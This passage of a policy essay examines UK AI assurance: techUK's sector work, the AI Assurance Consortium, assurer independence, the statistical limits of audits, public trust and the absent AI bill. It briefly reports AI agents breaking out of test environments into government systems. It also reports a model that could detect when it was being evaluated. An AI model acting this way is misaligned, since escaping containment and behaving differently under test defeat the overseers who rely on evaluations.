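Financial services were comparatively advanced, because banks have long had to validate the models they use to measure risk and could adapt those methods to AI. Schools were in a much weaker position because they often lack the capacity to check suppliers' claims about their products, even though the education sector is responsible for more than nine million learners. In health care, digital maturity varied between NHS trusts. In defence, systems must work while an enemy is trying to make them fail, so techUK recommended continuous adversarial testing.

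techUK made three recommendations. Organisations should build on established frameworks rather than create new ones, each sector should adapt the common principles to its own duties and skills, and sectors should have formal ways to share what they learn, including joint pilots. The recommendation to adapt is well supported by *Going pro*, where practitioners complained that ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, was too vague to apply consistently even within one industry. But adaptation and consolidation can conflict. If every sector writes its own version of a framework, an assurer who works in several has more documents to follow than before.

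One event per sector is enough to collect examples and hear what people find difficult. It can't show how common good practice is, partly because attendees are probably more interested in AI assurance than their colleagues.

### The AI Assurance Consortium

BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, chairs the Consortium, which launched in June 2026. BCS had already called for AI assurance professionals to be registered. In its first year, the Consortium is supposed to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework for different assurance roles, and a map of the information assurers need from clients.

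techUK leads the Industry Advisory Group, which is meant to represent companies that build, buy and use AI as well as those that make assurance tools. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, and the AI Security Institute lead related work on innovation and measurement.

As of late September 2026, techUK described the code, the framework and the map as "underway", and still listed the lack of an agreed competency framework among the sector's problems. The Consortium was not behind schedule, since its first year runs until June 2027. NPL's new Centre for AI Measurement, which is meant to help make test results comparable, had launched.

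(techUK still called the sponsoring department DSIT that September. Its agenda for the 2026 Summit lists an official from "DBIST", which could be a new name or a misprint.)

### Who pays, who opens the door and who writes the rules

DSIT calls assurance firms "third-party" if they are independent of the companies they assess, even though those companies are usually their customers. Groves and colleagues define the term more strictly. In their glossary, an assurer that has a contract with the company it assesses is a second party, and only an assurer without one is a third party. They accept that the distinction can be unclear in practice, but by their definition, much of what DSIT calls the third-party market is probably second-party.

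An assurer who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The problem gets worse if a firm advises a client on its processes and later audits them, because it is assessing its own work.

Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors have a supervisor, such as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States. Groves and colleagues conclude that any certification scheme for AI assurers will need a way to punish malpractice, and two of their interviewees suggested giving that job to regulators. The Consortium's code will be voluntary, so by itself it will do little to deter assurers from being lenient.

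Assurers also depend on clients for access to training data, the model itself, or records of how the company manages it, depending on the service. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that works on responsible AI, reports that assurers often face barriers to the systems and documents they need. The Consortium's map should help, because a refusal is easier to notice once both sides know what a proper audit requires. Confidentiality is partly a technical problem, and the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted secure environments for evaluating models. But unless the law requires access, a client can still refuse it, and the assurer must then either do a less thorough audit or give up the fee.

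The third objection is that industry helps to write the rules. techUK's members include companies that sell assurance, such as Advai and Holistic AI, and companies that assurers would assess. BCS also has interests. It says the Roadmap reflects its members' long-standing recommendations, and it already offers a certificate in the ethical building of AI. Groves and colleagues warn that without a trusted body in charge, actors with other motives could capture the industry. They found that several interviewees thought their own organisation was the best one to set standards or certify people.

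They also give the best argument for involving industry, which is that people who don't do the work may write rules that nobody can follow. One auditor told them that the audit requirements in the EU's Digital Services Act were so demanding that the market had largely gone to the four biggest accountancy and consulting firms, so leaving the rules to lawmakers also has risks.

The most important question is whether the rules will be demanding. Another auditor complained that a company can meet some criteria in ISO/IEC 42001 by doing either almost nothing or an enormous amount. Many interviewees feared that simple yes-or-no checks would lead to "compliance-washing", in which a company looks well governed on paper. A good test of the Consortium's code will be whether it stops firms from selling both advice and audits to the same client, because some of the companies advising on the code could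 lose money from such a rule.

### Insurers, investors and procurement

The market also needs demand for rigorous assurance. In June 2026 techUK wrote, without giving figures, that investors now require evidence of assurance before they invest, that insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and that procurement teams are starting to put AI governance into contracts. A year earlier, *Going pro* cited evidence that demand for third-party assurance had lagged behind supply.

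Insurers and investors are promising buyers of AI assurance, partly because they have better incentives. A company that commissions an audit of its own product would like a clean report. An insurer that has to pay if the product causes harm, or an investor about to buy a stake, would rather know about the faults.

Insurance may also help with the problem of benefits that go to other people. An article published by LawAI, a research organisation on law and AI, compares insuring the companies that build the most advanced AI to fire insurance. The owner of a fire-resistant house has no financial reason to count the protection it gives the neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole street does. Insurance would work less well for harms that never lead to a claim, such as when a loan applicant is wrongly rejected and never finds out.

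Procurement could reach many more companies, since most organisations buy AI rather than build it. An interviewee from a multinational consulting firm told Groves and colleagues about asking a supplier to go through certification. The supplier found the process very intensive, but could then work with many of the firm's competitors too. Buyers are not always well placed to ask for certification, though. techUK's *Growing the UK’s AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026), a guest article on research by the Alan Turing Institute's security centre and Imperial College London, lists slow procurement and confusion about what assurers offer among the barriers to demand.

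In July 2025, Groves and colleagues recommended that policymakers promote the AI Management Essentials tool to companies that buy AI, but DSIT dropped the tool seven months later.

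## Whether assurance can earn public trust in AI

After DSIT dropped AI Management Essentials, most British companies could still decide for themselves whether to obtain assurance. techUK thinks assurance can win people's trust in AI on roughly those terms. It hasn't set out the whole argument in one place, but its publications suggest four premises:

1. Lack of trust slows the use of AI. In its programme for the 2026 Summit, techUK calls trust "the defining currency of adoption".
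2. Assurance produces evidence that an AI system is trustworthy. After the 2025 Summit, techUK wrote of building justified trust "through robust scientific testing".
3. People who receive this evidence will trust AI accordingly. techUK implies this when it calls assurance "the infrastructure of justified trust".
4. Voluntary assurance and existing regulators will lead enough companies to obtain it. techUK doesn't say this outright, but techUK's *AI & Data* page says it has long wanted regulation that is "pragmatic, flexible and pro-innovation".

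Daley has mainly endorsed the reliance on existing regulators under her own name. When the government published the AI White Paper in March 2023, its press release quoted her welcoming an approach that would promote innovation by applying principles in context. She also told the government to make regulators' capacity, expertise and coordination a priority. The quotations above for the other premises come from techUK texts that don't carry her name.

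### Whether distrust slows adoption

Ministers and MPs share techUK's view of trust. According to techUK, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said at the 2025 Summit that productivity gains depend on how fast organisations adopt AI, and that adoption depends on widespread confidence. He named business leaders' ethical concerns as a major barrier. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that AI will not spread through the economy if people don't trust it. They thought recent incidents had damaged trust, including cases where AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems.

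(The committee shadows the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, so the "DBIST" on techUK's 2026 agenda was a real department and not a misprint.)

The December 2024 Summit gives some reason to doubt that AI adoption depends on public trust. According to Computer Weekly's *Digital Ethics Summit 2024*, delegates expected 2025 to be the "year of diffusion" for AI and said trust in government and corporations was at an all-time low. If they were right about both, AI can spread quickly among people who don't trust the organisations using it.

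Andrew Pakes, the Labour MP for Peterborough, offered an explanation at that Summit. He said people love their gadgets but also remember the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the prosecution of hundreds of innocent people, and they distrust government IT and large corporations. Someone can use a chatbot every day and still object when the council uses AI to assess their benefits. People may also have no say in whether AI is used on them. A job applicant can't opt out of the software an employer uses to sift applications, so their distrust won't show up in adoption figures.

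The premise is more plausible for organisations deciding whether to buy AI. Leanne Allen of KPMG told the same Summit that most organisations adopt AI rather than build it, and want assurance that it is safe and reliable. For now they often have to rely on a contract in which the supplier says it has followed ethical standards. Better evidence might well persuade a cautious bank to buy. But the bank's customers might never hear about that evidence, so adoption could rise without any change in public trust.

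### What testing can show

A panel at the 2025 Summit discussed whether that year had been the breakthrough for AI assurance. techUK reports that the panellists saw it as a transitional year. They wanted testers to repeat their tests over time and adapt them to each context, and they "acknowledged the impossibility of testing for everything".

An AI system can pass an audit and still make many mistakes in use. Suppose an auditor checks a loan-scoring system on 300 randomly chosen applications and finds no mistakes. If the system's true error rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At an error rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. But a system with an error rate of 0.5% would get a clean result more than one time in five, and it would make about 5,000 mistakes in a million applications. The auditor would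 need around 300,000 tests without a mistake to be equally confident that the rate is below one in 100,000.

The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble those the system will meet later, and that the system behaves the same way in both. Applicants change and companies update their models, so the panel wanted repeated and live testing. The assumption about behaviour is also in doubt for the most capable models. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported more signs that the model could detect when it was being evaluated.

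Practitioners at the 2025 Summit said that most AI failures are human rather than technical, and Rumman Chowdhury argued that current benchmarks focus more on technical capabilities than on effects on society. She was more hopeful about letting ordinary people test generative AI, since they can draw on their own experience and don't need to know how to program.

Incomplete evidence is still useful. Those 300 clean tests would be very strong evidence that the system gets fewer than one application in twenty wrong. But they support a claim about only one system and one use, and claims made for assurance tend to be broader. Narayan told the 2025 Summit that assurance offers an evidence-based way to demonstrate that AI can be trusted. To assess that claim, an auditor would need to know which AI he meant and what it would be used for.

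Auditors also need to agree on what counts as a good test. Melissa Heikkilä, then a senior reporter at *MIT Technology Review*, told the 2024 Summit that "no one can agree how to do a proper audit" and that each company had its own definitions. The AI Assurance Consortium and NPL's measurement centre are now working on parts of this problem.

### What makes people comfortable with AI

In March 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *How do people feel about AI?*, a survey of 3,513 UK residents carried out in late 2024. In the survey, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the institutes' previous survey, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm. These answers are two years old and predate the incidents that worried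 the MPs, so opinion may have changed.

The answers fit Birtwistle's point that people trust planes because a well-equipped regulator oversees them. In a similar system for AI, assurance could supply the evidence, since a regulator needs to know what is wrong with a product before it can sensibly stop it. But assurance alone doesn't give anyone the power to act.

The survey is a limited guide to policy because it measures what people say would make them comfortable, which may differ from how they behave. Comfort is also different from justified trust, since a weak, unenforced law might reassure people as much as a good one, at least until something went wrong.

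Very little assurance evidence reaches the public. Even companies that pay for an audit struggle to judge its quality, and a rejected loan applicant usually doesn't know there was an audit. Most people would therefore have to trust the assessor, who is often paid by the company being assessed.

Good evidence should sometimes reduce trust. If an audit finds that a recruitment system is biased, applicants who learn of it should trust the system less until the company fixes it. techUK and ministers mostly discuss assurance as a way to raise confidence and speed up adoption, but it will do so only if the systems turn out to be good. Companies would show they want justified trust, and not merely more trust, by publishing bad results along with good ones.

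Several speakers at the 2024 Summit thought trust depended on something other than assurance. Pakes said that people need to feel change is being done with them rather than to them. Jeni Tennison, founder of Connected By Data, which campaigns on data governance, wanted developers to work with civil society and the public from early on. Hetan Shah, chief executive of the British Academy, recalled the Big Society, the Conservative-led government's programme after 2010 for citizens to take on more local services. He thought the idea behind it was respectable, but the programme became tied to cuts, and volunteers replaced paid library staff. He said citizens won't like it if the same happens with AI.

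It isn't obvious how assurance would address Shah's concern. An auditor can find that a council's chatbot gives correct answers, but residents may still be angry that the council closed the front desk. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, which makes open-source software, asked for something closer to what techUK offers. She said people couldn't be expected to trust AI in health care without understanding more about its data, its training and the reasons for its decisions. She proposed openness, which would let outsiders check the evidence, including people the developer hadn't chosen.

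### Voluntary assurance or legal duties

There is a good case for starting with existing regulators. A medicines regulator already understands clinical evidence and a financial regulator understands lending, so each can apply general principles to AI in a field it knows. A single set of detailed rules would have to cover both medical scans and loans, and might soon be out of date.

The approach depends on regulators having enough capacity and coordinating with one another, a condition Daley set in 2023. techUK (2026) was still asking for clearer coordination, this time between regulators and the NHS, when it responded in February 2026 to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency's call for evidence on AI. Some products are also not fully covered by any regulator. Panellists at the 2025 Summit said that the law doesn't adequately cover companion AI (chatbots that people treat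 as friends or partners), despite serious psychological risks.

Voluntary assurance also tends to attract the more careful companies, because a company that expects to do well in an audit has more reason to commission one than a company that suspects it would fail. The public may therefore learn least about the systems they most need to know about. Customers, insurers and investors can partly correct this by insisting on evidence, but many of the people AI affects belong to none of these groups.

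The MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee saw the same problem at the frontier. The AI Security Institute tests advanced models because developers let it. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to a model before release, or that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a developer disagree about safety. It listed ten gaps in the UK's framework, among them:

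- no independent verification of companies' safety claims
- no mandatory reporting of incidents
- no power to restrict or halt deployment
- inadequate liability and redress for people who are harmed

The committee agrees with techUK that trust drives adoption and that the UK could become a leading exporter of AI assurance. But it disagrees about whether cooperation is enough, and recommends a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, alongside narrower laws and a framework of digital rights.

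Assurance is least able to replace redress. Audits are meant to find faults before they hurt anyone, but they will miss some. Someone who loses a job or a loan because of a missed fault needs a way to get the decision corrected, and perhaps compensation. Liability could also increase demand for good audits, because a company that has to pay for its mistakes has a stronger reason to look for them.

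Critics at the 2024 Summit wanted regulation that treats AI as a "socio-technical" system, in which people, institutions and the technology shape each other. They said most existing frameworks were too "high level and vague". These complaints support firmer, more specific oversight, though Computer Weekly doesn't quote any speaker proposing a legal duty to commission audits.

Industry's reply is partly about cost. techUK wants any AI law to be proportionate and to avoid accidentally making it harder for companies to enter the market or grow. The worry is reasonable, because the fixed cost of an audit burdens a small company much more than a large one. That supports lighter duties for small firms and low-risk uses, but it doesn't justify letting a large bank skip an audit of its loan decisions.

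The other objections are that law is inflexible and that Parliament might rush it. The 2025 panel that worried about companion AI also cautioned against rushing legislation before anyone fully understands the landscape. techUK lists Daley among the panellists but doesn't say who gave the warning. The panel's two points are in tension, because users of companion chatbots face the risks while legislation is delayed.

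techUK does accept legal duties in a neighbouring field. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers essential services across many sectors and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with fines for those that cut corners. In its analysis of the King's Speech, techUK (2026) broadly welcomed the bill's direction. Its main complaint, in a briefing for Parliament, was that the bill leaves substantial detail to secondary legislation and guidance, and techUK asked for greater legal certainty. Leaving the detail until later is also what makes a law flexible. techUK can reasonably want some of each, but more flexibility for the government usually means less certainty for companies.

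### The AI bill that hasn't arrived

As of early December 2026, the UK government has not introduced an AI bill. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new Labour government said it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models. According to Chambers' *UK AI Bill Loading Considerations for General Counsel*, ministers then postponed a short, focused bill in favour of a broader one, which could have come as early as May 2026. The King's Speech that month announced 37 bills, but Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* found no plans among them for further AI regulation.

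Peers continued to press the government to legislate on AI. In February, Holmes (2026) rejected the "wait and see" approach in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* and called for a single bill covering every sector. A speaker in the Lords on 4 June pointed out that the government was legislating across sectors on cyber security but hesitating to do the same for AI safety, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026).

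techUK's own analysis of the May programme didn't discuss the missing bill. It gave more attention to the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let regulators suspend particular rules temporarily so that companies can try out new products. techUK welcomed this, while noting that not all such "sandboxes" have been useful. On an AI law itself, techUK says that the government is preparing to legislate and sets out what it would want: a fair division of liability between the companies that build and use AI, timely and expert oversight, and proportionate rules. So its public position is to shape a bill rather than oppose one.

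The government's language became tougher in autumn 2026. At the 2025 Summit, Narayan had said that commercial incentives, ethics and the national interest were powerfully aligned. On 12 October 2026, he told Parliament that the government could not rely on AI developers alone to judge how dangerous their products are and to control the dangers (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He announced work on how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm and said the government was considering whether to strengthen the cyber bill, but he did not announce an AI bill.

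A week later ministers tabled an amendment to the cyber bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. In the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads it much more broadly, as giving the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

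On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office set out four guardrails that Burnham wants other countries to agree to during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 (*Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). One is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that this agreement would come before any dedicated UK law.

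*Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a new law on frontier AI and said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. His main reason was that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models, which mostly come from abroad. Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

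This is a serious argument about frontier developers, who could decline to release a model in Britain. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in the country. But Reynolds's argument has little bearing on the British organisations that use AI. A rule requiring a lender to audit its scoring system, or an employer to let applicants appeal, would regulate the lender or employer rather than the developer. Most of techUK's work on assurance is about everyday uses like these.

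### The tenth Summit

techUK scheduled its tenth Digital Ethics Summit for 2 December 2026, in the middle of this debate. Walker was to open it, followed by a session in which young people would say what they hoped for from AI and what worried them. The agenda doesn't name Daley.

Although techUK had promoted assurance for several years, in the programme it still listed "whether AI assurance is the answer to building trust and confidence" among the questions that had emerged since 2017. It also observed that people often invoke trust more than they define it.

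A panel on trust was due to discuss what techUK called the "anticipated bill", and whether regulating frontier models would serve the UK better than voluntary standards, testing facilities, talent and investment. The planned speakers, who had different stakes in the answer, included Lord Clement-Jones, who speaks for the Liberal Democrats on AI in the Lords; Rachel Coldicutt of the research organisation Careful Industries; and David Sully, who runs the assurance company Advai, one of the Summit's sponsors.

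The afternoon programme covered some of the limits of testing. Four practitioners were to give short talks on how assurance works in practice, including one on moving from "model assurance to mission assurance", which means examining the infrastructure around a model and the consequences of using it. Another panel was to look for work that no institution yet does.

techUK also gave the Ada Lovelace Institute a session on putting things right after AI has caused harm. The description said that discussion of harm had mostly stayed with anticipating risks, and that institutions would have to acknowledge and address real experiences of harm to build public trust. Participants were to work out together what repair might involve, on the understanding that people who have been harmed may not all want the same thing.
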